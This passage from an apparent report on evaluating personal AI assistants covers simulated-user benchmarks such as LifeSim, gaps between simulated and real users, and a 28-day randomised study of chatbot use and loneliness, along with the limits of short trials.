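This design suits only prompts that are harmless to withhold. An assistant shouldn't decide at random whether to tell Joan that her son's school is closing. The design also measures only effects within the next hour or so. Comparing Joan's Tuesdays with her Wednesdays wouldn't show whether a year of suggestions had made her fitter or left her unable to take a walk without one.

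### Simulated users

With simulated users, researchers can test an assistant on months of someone's life in an afternoon, without risk to anybody. Duan, Huang and Wei (2026), in *LifeSim*, generated such users from the belief-desire-intention model:

1. The program draws a user from a pool of a million profiles, and gives them a route through the day based on real data about people's movements.
2. At some points on the route, a language model guesses what is going on in the user's life, given the time, place and weather. These guesses are the user's short-term beliefs.
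3. The program retrieves nine things that such a user might want help with, which are the desires. It removes those that don't fit the situation and ranks the rest.
4. It picks one as the intention, and usually picks a high-ranked one. If all nine remain, the top one has a 63% chance and the second a 23% chance.
5. A language model plays the user and talks to the assistant.

Unlike in real life, the researchers know the right answer because they assigned the intention. In 1,200 scenarios, GPT-5 scored 79.5 out of 100 for recognising intentions the user stated and 52.2 for those the user only implied. With extra reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest on implied intentions, at 59.3, but it had also written the scenarios, which may have helped. As the conversation history grew, assistants continued to satisfy stated intentions but got worse at satisfying implied ones.

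LifeSim's simulated users keep the same long-term preferences, so it can't test whether an assistant would notice a change in them, such as Joan giving up on Lisbon. The evidence that these users are realistic comes mostly from language models, plus three people who rated 30 scenarios. Duan and colleagues showed that the conversations look plausible, but not the harder claim that people behave that way.

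Direct comparisons between simulated users and real people are discouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models as customers of an AI agent, using 165 tasks such as changing a flight. On an index of resemblance to real users, groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best model scored 76.0. Simulated customers were too polite, gave all their details at once, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake. The agent appeared more successful with them than it was with people, and they rated it too kindly. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

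*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Simulated users worked worst as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

Testing whether an assistant can detect biases also requires simulated people who have them. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which language models reproduced well-known average results for groups of people, such as the effect of wording on choices. But *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports that models told to act like people mostly failed to match how those biases change when people have more to think about. A simulated user might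 therefore be as biased on a day off as after a twelve-hour shift.

The biases can also come from whatever the model has just read. In *Mimicry without understanding*, ChatGPT by default weighted losses only 1.09 times as heavily as gains. After reading the summary of a paper reporting that people strongly dislike losses, it weighted them about 1.5 times as heavily in one experiment and 1.8 times in another. An assistant that finds biases in simulated users may therefore only be recognizing textbook descriptions of them. Simulated users are useful for finding an assistant's failures, since an assistant that misses a textbook case will probably miss a subtle one, but success with them is much weaker evidence that the assistant can recognize biases in real people.

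### Does the help improve the person's life?

To answer this, researchers have to randomise people and follow them over time. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran what may be the largest such study of chatbots to date, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups.

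Across all groups, people ended the month very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. With time spent held constant, emotional dependence on the chatbot was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice, on a scale from 1 to 5. Personal topics left people 0.03 points lonelier than a free choice of topic did, on a scale from 1 to 4, but 0.06 points less dependent.

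Holding time constant makes the result for voices hard to interpret. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people using text, and people who talked for longer were more dependent. If the voice caused the extra talking, adjusting for time removes part of the voice's effect, so the 0.11 doesn't measure what would happen if a company switched everyone to that voice.

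Those who used the chatbot most also became lonelier and socialised less. But Fang and colleagues didn't randomise how long people talked, and someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more. They controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them afterwards.

The study also can't show whether a user model helps, because it didn't vary what the chatbot knew. Testing this would take at least three groups: one with no assistant, one with an assistant that has no user model, and one with the same assistant plus a user model. The difference between the last two would show how much the user model contributed. The Taipei tutoring trial came closest to making that comparison.

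### What a month misses

Mitchell and colleagues compare controlled trials with field studies and simulations. Trials can isolate causes, but people drop out, and those who stay know that researchers are reading their conversations. Field studies of ordinary chat logs avoid this but can't separate the chatbot's effects from everything else in people's lives, and companies own most of the logs. Simulations become less realistic the longer they run. The longest controlled study that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted 12 weeks, while Joan will have her assistant for about 60 years.

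Slow effects are the most obvious kind that a trial can miss. If Fang and colleagues had split their participants into two equal groups, the smallest difference they could reliably have detected would have been roughly 0.1 points on their five-point scale of socialising. An assistant that reduced socialising by 0.01 points a month would have looked harmless, but if the effect continued at that rate, the reduction would reach 1.2 points after ten years.

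Short studies also contain few of the events that make a user model wrong. If people experience a birth, bereavement or divorce once every five years on average, only about 15 of 981 participants would have one in 28 days. People's goals also have little time to change, so a system that never updated its model of them could do well.

Longer conversations don't solve this, because the gaps between conversations matter. Mitchell and colleagues compare someone who mentions low mood ten times in one conversation with someone who mentions it once a week for ten weeks. The first may be curious about the subject, while the second may be getting ill. The two transcripts could be the same length, and an assistant that judges time by the amount of text would treat them alike.

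Companies could run longer trials fairly cheaply. When OpenAI limited the first release of dots, it could have chosen recipients at random from the people who wanted one and compared them with those still waiting. The British pension studies used a random order of enrolment in much the same way. To find out whether people were losing skills, researchers could ask volunteers to manage without the assistant for one week a year. They would have to exclude tasks that are dangerous to forget, such as taking medication.

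Such a trial could follow people for a few years at most before the waiting group lost patience. In a thirty-year trial, the assistant that Joan started with would have been replaced many times before the results were available.
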